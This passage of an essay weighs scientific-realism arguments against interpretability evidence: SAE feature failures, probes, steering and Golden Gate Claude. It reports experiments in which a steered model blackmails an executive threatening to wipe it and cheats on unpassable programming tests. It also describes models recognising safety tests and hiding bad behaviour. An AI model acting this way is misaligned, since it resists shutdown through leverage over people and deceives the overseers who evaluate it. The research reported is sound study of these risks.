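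The same choice arises for labels. If "the deception feature" means whatever direction in the network has certain effects on the output, the label refers to something real as long as some direction has those effects, even if that direction has nothing to do with deception. A label used this way is hard to get wrong, so the fact that it refers supports the claim that the network computes with something, but not the claim that the label describes what that something represents.

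### Keeping the parts that did the work

Psillos also defended *selective realism*, on which a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it. Laplace's correction needs the assumption that a sound wave warms the air faster than the heat can escape. It doesn't matter whether heat is a fluid or a form of motion, so the success gave no support to the fluid. Votsis gives another example. Caloric theorists said that a heated body expands because particles of caloric repel one another and raise the pressure inside it. Physicists now attribute the pressure to the motion of ordinary particles, but they still think that adding heat raises the pressure and that the pressure makes the body expand. (Structural realists would keep only relations like these.)

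Laudan considered a simple version of this reply and thought it conceded too much. Realists wanted evidence for a theory to support its deepest claims as well as its observable ones, but if the evidence supports only some parts of the theory, the deepest claims may be left unsupported. A selective realist can accept this. Stanford (2003) raises a more serious objection in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*. Selective realists use present theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts were responsible for its success, so it is hardly surprising that the two sets match. Maxwell could not have separated the parts of his own theory this way, because he thought light waves had to be waves in something. We may be no better at telling which parts of our own theories don't contribute to their success. Vickers considers a method for identifying at least some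 of these parts in advance.

Neural networks seem to offer such a recipe. Researchers can delete a feature and see whether the predictions get worse, without waiting a century for a better theory. This is an advantage, but the test only shows which features a network uses, and a useful feature can still refer to nothing real. A model trained to predict the text of books about heat from 1800 would need to keep track of caloric, which doesn't exist, and removing its caloric feature would presumably make its predictions worse.

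### Which past should we count?

To apply the pessimistic induction to features, we need a population of past successes to sample from. There are at least three candidates, and they lead to different conclusions.

Past neural networks don't provide a record of failures like the one Laudan drew from past scientific theories. He could identify failures only because later scientists had theories that left no room for caloric or the ether. Developers replaced GPT-3 because newer models did better, and nobody had to conclude that its features referred to nothing. Researchers can check a network's internals against the truth in a few artificial worlds, such as Othello and simulated planets, but these are too few and too unusual to give a failure rate. Networks trained on much the same text are also likely to share mistakes, so a thousand of them may amount to only a few independent cases.

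Dieks's point about method is more worrying here than the historical record. Training adjusts a network until it predicts well, whatever its internals are like, so success on data similar to the training data is roughly what we should expect whether or not its features refer to real things. Realists have a stronger argument if they use the stricter standard mentioned earlier, which counts only success after changes that the training data did not cover.

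Past interpretations fit Laudan's argument more closely. People proposed them and used them to make successful predictions, and others later replaced some of them with better ones. But we should be careful about what counts as a replacement. Votsis describes how scientists split concepts that had stopped working, as when physicists divided mass into rest mass and relativistic mass. Features also split in larger dictionaries, as when a single "San Francisco" feature became eleven, but this happens because the dictionary has more room, not because the original feature was shown to be a mistake. Lange's point about turnover applies too, since researchers might revise the label of one difficult feature many times and never need to revise the others.

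The remaining candidate is the concepts in the training data, and here Laudan's list applies almost unchanged.

### Could a network inherit a failed concept?

Nothing obvious would prevent this. Andrews argues that machine learning is never free of theory, because successful induction always requires background assumptions. A language model also takes in its writers' concepts wholesale. In the example of the books from 1800, the model might well develop one feature for caloric and another for oxygen. Both would help with prediction, and an interpreter could label both correctly. As with the hoax about the bridge, nothing in the activations would show that only oxygen was real.

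A current model is also trained on text explaining that caloric doesn't exist, so it can represent caloric as a discarded idea. It can't learn the same about concepts that scientists will discard in the future, because nobody has written about their failure yet.

Networks can also learn false claims about real things. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* describes a rule-based system that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a patient's risk, because the records reflected the extra care those patients received. The researchers were sure that neural networks trained for the same task had learned this too, though it would have been harder to see. "Asthma" refers to a real condition, so this error is more like the geologists' belief that continents were fixed than like the belief in caloric.

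Votsis doubts that features can be empty in the way that concepts can. He uses "feature" for any variable in a model, and such variables are measurable by definition, so they always measure something. They can only be *mistargeted*, meaning they measure something other than what we intended. This is right about the vehicle, since anyone with access to the model can read off the activity of 34M/31164353, but it doesn't follow that the content is real. Scientists who used calorimeters to measure caloric were also measuring something, but it wasn't a quantity of fluid. Whether we call "caloric" empty or mistargeted depends on how wrong scientists can be about something and still refer to it, which is the question that divided Laudan from Hardin and Rosenberg.

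How worried we should be about a particular feature therefore depends on the kind of concept it involves. Laudan's list consists mostly of things that people postulated to explain what they saw. It includes nothing like the Golden Gate Bridge, which millions of people have driven across, so the history of science gives us almost no reason to doubt that the bridge exists, though the feature's label could still be wrong. Features for theoretical entities in physics or medicine are about as risky as the theories they come from. "Deception" and "sadness" are harder to classify. Most people consider them obviously real, but Paul Churchland has argued that our everyday psychological concepts belong to a folk theory that neuroscience may eventually replace, much as chemists replaced phlogiston. If he is right, a network trained on human writing would have learned that theory from us, and learning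 it would help the network predict what we write.

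## How often have interpretability's own findings failed to hold up?

Interpretability is far younger than chemistry or optics, but its researchers regularly test their methods, and several popular ones have done badly. If most of the field's past findings were wrong, we would have some reason to distrust a label like "the Golden Gate Bridge" before looking at the evidence for it. But a finding can fail even when the label is fair, because the feature may not be a unit that the network uses.

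### Neurons with one meaning

Researchers studying image classifiers often looked at the pictures that activated a neuron most strongly and named the neuron after what those pictures had in common. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, described neurons in the classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, but also one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called *polysemantic*. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, gives polysemantic neurons as the reason single neurons and attention heads proved inadequate as the basic units of a network.

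The general claim failed, but many particular claims held up. The curve neurons still respond to curves, and calling the other neuron a cat-face detector would have correctly described part of what it does. This resembles the discovery that "jade" covers two different minerals more than the discovery that phlogiston doesn't exist.

### Heat maps, probes and top examples

A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over an image to show which pixels mattered most to a classifier's answer. The maps often looked convincing because they picked out the animal the classifier had named. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal under this test. Maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly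 changed when the researchers randomized the upper layers. These methods behaved rather like edge detectors, and the outline of a bird looks like an explanation of the answer "bird" whatever the network is doing. Other methods, such as Grad-CAM, passed the test.

A powerful probe can mislead too, as the case of piece colour in Othello-GPT suggested. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict the labels. These have nothing to do with language, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

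$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe for parts of speech is right 95% of the time, but a probe of the same kind gets 90% on arbitrary labels, the 95% is weak evidence that the network encodes parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that this gap, which they call selectivity, was small for popular probes with several layers and larger for linear probes. Researchers kept using probes, but high accuracy alone was no longer much evidence that a network encodes a property.

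*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, examines the practice of labeling parts of a network by the text that activates them most. The researchers read the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT and found a clear pattern. When they took the sentences from a different collection of text, they found a different but equally clear pattern. The same happened with directions that combine many neurons. Each pattern was real within its own collection, but a researcher who had seen only one collection would have given the neuron too simple a label.

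This result could also apply to sparse autoencoder features, though the Golden Gate feature has at least held up on photographs, a new kind of data.

### Splitting dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders then seemed to offer better units than single neurons. Some researchers conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's "true features". Leask and colleagues call such a set *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit in it breaks down into smaller ones). A canonical set would be valuable for safety because someone could in principle check that no unit in it was dangerous.

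One early sign of trouble was *feature splitting*. A small dictionary might have one feature for text in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), while a larger dictionary has three, for letters, digits and encoded text. To find out what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues moved features between dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, and measured the reconstruction error. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these to the smaller dictionary generally reduced its error. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some things as well as describing others more coarsely.

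Larger dictionaries also have the opposite problem of merging separate features into one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary might learn these six features, but a larger one can learn nine combinations, such as "blue square" and "red circle", so that only one feature is active for each object. This lowers the sparsity penalty, although the nine features contain no new information.

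Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

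This is reasonable evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, but it doesn't show that every feature that can be broken down this way is a combination. The second SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions. "Einstein" might also resemble "scientist" because the model treats them similarly, just as the Alcatraz feature lies near the Golden Gate feature without being part of it.

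Splitting counts as a failure only if a network has one true decomposition, which Williams and colleagues doubt. Biologists can describe a neuron as a single part that fires or in terms of the ion channels that make it fire, and neither description is the only real one. This is a good defence of splitting, but not of features that fail to do what their labels imply.

### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes one such failure, in a study of the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one feature seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of 1. But the feature was inactive on the word "short", although the model can spell that word.

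A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction had a small "starts with S" component. This component was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. Deleting it had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. They say the specific feature has *absorbed* the general one.

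Training rewards absorption whenever one property always comes with another. Let **s** and **t** be directions for "starts with S" and "short", at right angles and of length 1. The activations for "short" then contain **s** + **t**. One dictionary can rebuild this with two features, while another can use a single feature whose direction is **s** + **t**. Under the loss given earlier for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, the sparsity penalties are

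$$\text{two features: } \lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{one feature: } \lambda\|\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}\| = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, so the second dictionary has the lower loss. Its "starts with S" feature works on other words and ignores "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Someone who relied on a "deception" feature to catch a model deceiving people could therefore miss any form of deception that had a feature of its own. Checking the feature's top examples would not reveal these misses, because they only include text where the feature is active.

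A linear probe still found a "starts with S" direction that worked on "short", so the model had kept the information, and the failure came from how the SAE's dictionary divided up the activations. No SAE feature matched the probes' overall performance.

### The same data with a different seed

If a dictionary lists the features a network really has, training the dictionary again should produce much the same list. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its results were robust to the random seed, the number that sets a training run's random choices, but it tested only two seeds.

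Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared individual features across SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that set the starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (identical directions score 1, and directions at right angles score 0).

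For Pythia 160M, a small open model, the dictionaries had about 33,000 features and shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries had 131,000 features and shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

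Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Earlier studies weren't exactly wrong to report more than 90% agreement for GPT-2, since they used smaller dictionaries and a different type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more than those that allow only a fixed number of active features. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries used a sparsity penalty but were very large, and larger dictionaries agree less, so it is hard to guess whether feature 34M/31164353 would reappear in a retrained dictionary.

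A larger study gives a more detailed picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. A feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others on average, but few features were near this average. Many came back almost every time, while a smaller group almost never did. (The smaller dictionaries, with 16,384 features, and a looser definition of a match may partly explain why agreement was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's tests.)

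The unstable features mattered much less to the model. Because unstable features are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four of them for every stable one, but deleting the stable ones still had a much larger effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features also tended to concern surface details. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of them but only 11% of the stable ones.

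The unstable features weren't pure noise, though. Together, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Two surveyors can map the same field accurately, one using north and east as axes and the other using north-east and north-west, because the choice of axes is arbitrary. If unstable features work the same way, researchers can treat the region as real without treating the separate directions as real.

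Stability across seeds is a useful requirement, but it isn't enough to show that a feature is real. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so we should expect the same error to appear across training runs.

### Readable features without learning

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models of between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE and used it to pick out the tokens on which the feature was active.

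The explanations often scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, particularly in the larger models. In a further control, the researchers replaced the numbers representing each token with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

The sparse structure of text may explain the control's result. Most words and topics are rare, and a random network can preserve much of this structure. A feature that responds to the word "bridge" in such a network may have an accurate label, even though the network has not learned to represent bridges and does nothing useful with the feature's activity. A label can therefore score well by describing the text accurately, even if it is wrong about what the network computes.

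Features in the later layers of trained networks did respond to a wider range of tokens than those in random networks, which usually responded to only one or a few. This counts in favour of the Golden Gate feature, because a random network might easily have a feature for the token "Golden", but it would be very surprising if the same feature responded to the bridge's name in other scripts and to photographs of it.

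*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on how well explanations predicted activity (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

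This restriction still left the SAEs a good deal of room to learn. A direction that starts at right angles to a target can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions completely, the SAEs did clearly worse on reconstruction (0.58 against 0.85) and on editing facts (at most 0.62 against at least 0.72). But one of these SAEs matched its ordinary counterpart at detecting concepts (both scored 0.70). With tens of thousands of features to choose from, at least one will often fit a concept by luck.

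The same researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four types of SAE they tried accounted for about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. This is another reason for caution about the 65% figure for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, although the experiment didn't include the older type of SAE used there. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

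### Google DeepMind changes course

An SAE could have all these faults and still be useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE features helped detect harmful intent in users' messages, including in new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Detectors built from a few SAE features seemed likely to generalize well because they would ignore irrelevant details of the training examples. But they did worse than simple linear probes. The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it had once named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

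*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. SAEs at first looked promising for several tasks, including finding misleading correlations in datasets, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says researchers were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare with.

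Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong thing. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that generalize better, he argued, because a detector's success also depends on whether the task suits a short list of concepts. A member of the team replied that a clear gap still suggests the SAE had missed the right concepts. The team member added that the decision was based on this experiment, several other failed applications, and known faults such as absorption.

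Marks seems right that the experiment can't show whether the features are real. Smith and colleagues accept that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case its absence from the SAE would not be an error. The probe's success shows that some direction separates harmful messages from harmless ones, but that direction could mix many concepts. The result is stronger evidence against the claim that SAEs find the concepts people need than against the claim that they find the concepts a model has.

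Marks also accepted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's computation should now be less optimistic. His own hopes had been lower, because he had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of clustering activations, loosely connected to the model's mechanisms.

Work on SAEs has continued since then. Gerasimov and colleagues list attempts to make dictionaries more stable by combining several runs, ordering the features by importance or training on text the model wrote itself. Their own method pools features from many runs and keeps those that reappear most often, which improves stability without noticeably worsening reconstruction. Other researchers have moved to *transcoders*, which imitate part of a network's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders and do not claim that their results apply to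 them.

### Findings that have lasted

Researchers have repeatedly found edge detectors in the first layers of image classifiers for more than a decade. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 have also held up well. Nick Cammarata and colleagues tested them on artificial curves at many angles and worked out from the weights how earlier layers build them. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they used this account to write weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved in much the same way.

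An *induction head* is a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If "Gate" followed "Golden" earlier in a text, the head makes "Gate" more likely the next time "Golden" appears. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on familiar phrases. The heads form quite suddenly during training, at the same time as models get better at using earlier parts of a text. Changing the architecture so that small models could form the heads sooner made this improvement come sooner too. For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause the improvement was mainly correlational.

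The curve detectors are single neurons and the induction heads are attention heads. Both findings held up even after researchers stopped hoping that neurons and attention heads would be a network's basic units. This fits selective realism, since the successful experiments depended on what particular neurons and heads do, not on a general theory about units.

Like the account of modular addition described earlier, each of these findings explains how a part of the network works and makes predictions about inputs chosen to test the explanation. A curve detector responds to curves in an image, and an induction head to repetition in a text, so neither has to refer to anything beyond the input. The fact that these findings have held up is good evidence that networks compute with some of the parts researchers have named, but it does little to show that a feature can refer to something outside the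 input, such as a bridge in California.

### Does the record support a pessimistic induction?

Interpretability's record is a reason to doubt general claims to have found a network's basic units. Neurons and attention heads did not turn out to be those units, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features don't seem to be either. Three cases are a very small sample, but they are a reason to doubt the next candidate until it has passed the tests that SAEs failed.

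We can conclude much less from the record about individual labels. Researchers found these failures by looking for them, often where they expected to find one. Someone would have to test a random sample of published labels thoroughly to estimate how often labels fail, and nobody seems to have done this. Splitting, absorption and instability are also all criticisms of one method, so counting each as a separate failed theory would make the record look worse than it is.

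Failures could be over-reported because a result against a popular method attracts attention, while few people publish a paper saying that an old label still works. They may also be under-reported, since most labels are never rechecked. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The criticisms also come from a small community. Neel Nanda, for example, co-wrote the Leask and Kantamneni studies, the DeepMind post, and the account of modular addition. But this suggests that the critics are not hostile to the field, and the post on SAE probing says that its researchers wanted SAEs to succeed.

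Most of the failed findings had not made the kind of novel prediction that realists care about. Saliency maps and lists of top examples mainly looked plausible, and the labels for BERT's neurons failed as soon as researchers tried them on new text. SAE explanations are a harder case because they did predict activity on passages the explainer had not seen, which would count as success by Laudan's standard and perhaps by a stricter one.

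The random networks help here because they show how often this sort of success occurs without learning. Let *T* now mean that a feature reflects something the network learned, and *S* that its explanation scores well. Bayes's theorem can be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(T\mid S)}{P(\neg T\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid T)}{P(S\mid \neg T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of features in trained networks score well and 75% of those in random networks do. If a feature had a 50% chance of reflecting something learned, scoring well would raise that chance to about 52%. Now suppose that 20% of features in trained networks respond to one concept across several languages, but only 1% of those in random networks do. Passing that test would raise the chance from 50% to about 95%.

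These percentages are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones, which historians of science can't easily do for theories like caloric. So far the controls mostly concern average scores. Heap and colleagues took a step towards a more demanding test by comparing how many different tokens features respond to.

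## Does steering a network through a feature show that the feature is real?

A comparison with random networks can show that a feature reflects something the network learned, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers intervene by turning the feature up or down, or swapping it for another, while the network runs, and see what happens to the output. Some scientific realists think that intervening gives better evidence that something is real than successful prediction does, and that this evidence holds up even if most theories turn out to be false.

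### Electrons that can be sprayed

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a search at Stanford for electric charges smaller than an electron's. The physicists gradually changed the charge on a small superconducting niobium ball. A friend told Hacking that they sprayed the ball with positrons to raise the charge and with electrons to lower it. Hacking says this made him a realist: "if you can spray them then they are real."

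Philosophers call this view *entity realism*. On this view, we should believe in the unobservable things that we can reliably use to produce effects, even if our theories about them fail. Members of one laboratory team can hold incompatible theories of the electron and still agree on how to fire electrons at a target. This looks like a good answer to Laudan's list of successful theories that later failed, because an entity realist's belief doesn't depend on the theories being true.

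Hacking's condition is stricter than his slogan. He thinks physicists should believe in a particle once they use it as a tool for studying something else. For example, physicists at Stanford's accelerator built a source of electrons with aligned spins and used those electrons to show that the weak nuclear force is not symmetric between left and right. Physicists who only experiment *on* a suspected particle need not believe in it, since they may find that it doesn't exist.

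Nancy Cartwright reached a similar position the same year in *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, by thinking about explanation. She argued that a cause must exist to explain anything, though a fundamental law can organise our calculations without being true. If stagnant water in the planter made her lemon tree sick, for example, there has to be water in the planter, and she can drill a hole to check.

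The standard objection is that we need a theory to know what we are manipulating. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated a compound of mercury and collected a gas that he took to be air without its phlogiston. A mouse lived in it about twice as long as he expected one to live in ordinary air. By his own account, he could remove phlogiston from air whenever he liked and use the result to keep animals alive. We can say he was making oxygen only because we have a later theory. An entity realist can correctly reply that there was something real in the jar, but Priestley's success wasn't enough to show him what it was.

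Axel Gelfert raised a different problem in *Manipulative Success and the Unreal* (2003), using cases such as the "holes" in semiconductors, which are places where an electron is missing. Engineers move holes around in transistors, although on the usual view only the electrons move. Being able to manipulate something may therefore not show that it is a real thing rather than a convenient way of describing many other things.

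Bence Nanay extended entity realism to the mind in *Entity realism about mental representations*. He argues that we have good reasons to believe in mental representations whether or not any representational theory of the mind is true. Features in a neural network seem even better suited to this argument because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can intervene on a network at any point and with any precision they like.

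### Turning up the bridge

To steer Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's researchers chose an activity *a* for feature *i* and changed the activations **x** in the middle layer to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (a - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Everything else in **x** stayed the same, including the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and the later layers ran as usual. A high value of *a* amplifies the feature. Setting *a* to zero removes it, which researchers call *ablation*.

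For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. When people asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

Hacking's slogan is too weak a test for networks, though. Electrons are hard to spray, so a physicist who manages it has learned a good deal about them. But anyone can add any list of numbers to a network's activations, even a random one, and a large enough change will nearly always have some effect. The evidence that a feature is real therefore has to come from which effects the change has. In this case they were very specific, and a random direction would be very unlikely to produce them.

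Another problem is the size of the change. In their demonstration, the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. Steering at that strength may show what the feature is connected to, but not what it does at normal levels.

### Desperation and cheating

Later experiments used gentler changes and measured the results. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer Anthropic model. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed directions that also varied in neutral text, which left one vector per emotion.

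The researchers first asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Then they steered the model with an emotion vector while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

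The most useful result comes from comparing steering with normal operation. Before steering, some vectors were more active on activities the model preferred, and others on activities it avoided. Across the 35 vectors the researchers tested, the correlation between a vector's activity and the model's preferences was a good predictor of the effect of steering with that vector (*r* = 0.85). If steering merely disrupted the model, we wouldn't expect its effects to follow a pattern that was already there.

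In another test, the model played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and might be about to wipe it. The researchers steered the model with vectors only 5% as long as the average activation. It blackmailed the executive in 72% of trials with "desperate" added, and in none with "desperate" subtracted or "calm" added. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly subtracted and about 70% with it strongly added.

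In one example, the model cheated under "desperate" steering without any visible sign of emotion in its reasoning. This suggests that the vector doesn't work only by making the model write desperate words that then lead it to cheat. The effects also differ between emotions in ways that a general disturbance wouldn't explain. "Happy" and "sad" steering both reduced blackmail. "Angry" steering increased it at lower strengths, but at higher strengths the model exposed the affair to the whole company, so it had nothing left to use as blackmail.

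Sofroniew and colleagues say that none of this implies that the model feels anything. The label "desperate" may also be inexact, since a vector for urgency, or for having run out of options, might increase cheating just as much.

### Exchanging a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether Claude models use concepts that they never put into words. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, gives each token in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. They measured how a small change at layer ℓ and position *t* affects the final layer at the same or a later position *t′*, and averaged this over positions and a thousand texts:

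$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{x}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{x}_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The model's final step turns activations into scores for tokens. Combining this step with $J_\ell$ gives the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two values and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

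Over 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, the exchange produced the right new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The answer "6" is more meaningful than "ant" would have been, because the directions were defined by their effects on the model's output, so an "ant" direction would be expected to produce the word "ant".

Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then computes the number of legs. If the "ant" direction simply contained a little of the "6" direction, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

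A further control tested which part of a vector changes the answer. The researchers built a second set of vectors for the hidden concepts by averaging activations, then split each vector into a part made of Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder worked in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through the first part. Steering with the whole vectors alone would not have shown that most of each vector had so little effect.

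*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses to the study from several outside experts invited by Anthropic. One of them, Neel Nanda, found the main claim convincing and repeated some of the experiments with his students on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Results involving several languages replicated well, but those on planning rhymes and on arithmetic did not, though Nanda thinks this could be due to the weaker model or to mistakes in the replication. For facts with a hidden step, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the hidden concepts, so the control that supported the spider result in Claude failed in Qwen, perhaps because the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs like France and Paris.

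One use of the method comes close to Hacking's stricter condition. In some safety tests, directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" were active, as though the model had recognised the test. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated these directions, the model sometimes showed bad behaviour that had been hidden. They were using the features as a tool to study something else: how the model would behave if it took the situation to be real. But Nanda points out that ablation may just stop the model from saying that it is in a test, and that what a model says affects what it does next. Until someone rules this out, we don't know that ablation works by removing the model's recognition of the test, as the labels suggest.

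### When other methods steer better

Steering is good evidence for the features in a dictionary only if those features steer well. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways of getting two Gemma 2 models to include a given concept in their answers. Another language model judged whether each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. An answer that failed completely on any of these got an overall score of zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than a vector made by subtracting one average activation from another.

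For an engineer this is a strong reason to use something else, but it matters less to an entity realist, because a thing can be real and still be a clumsy tool. A more worrying problem is that several methods give different directions for the same concept, and many of these directions steer the model to some extent. If every direction that steers were a real unit, there would be far too many units. It seems more likely that the directions overlap with something the model uses, as the whole vectors did in the experiment with hidden concepts.

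*AxBench* also raises a problem about labels. Its concepts came from feature labels that a language model wrote after seeing the text that activates each feature. Dana Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, found that features with a clear pattern in the input rarely also had a clear effect on the output. When they left out features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and was competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

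This means the dictionaries can still be useful tools. But if researchers keep only the features that steer well, the success of those features is weak evidence about a typical feature. The Golden Gate feature was also selected, and it is unusual because both what activates it and how it affects the output are clear. That supports realism about this feature but is weak evidence about the other 34 million.

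### Pathways that normally do nothing

Changing a network's activity along a direction can have exactly the effect a researcher predicted even if the network never uses that direction. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda explained how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They studied *patching*, in which researchers copy the activity along one direction from one run of a network into another.

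Suppose a network has to answer "Mary" or "John". Along a direction **u**, the activity is +1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but later layers ignore **u**. Later layers do respond to another direction, **w**, but the activity along **w** is always 0 on ordinary text. Let both directions have length 1 and be at right angles. A researcher who looks for the direction with the largest effect may settle on a mixture of the two, $\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{w})/\sqrt{2}$. Patching **v** from a Mary text into a John text gives

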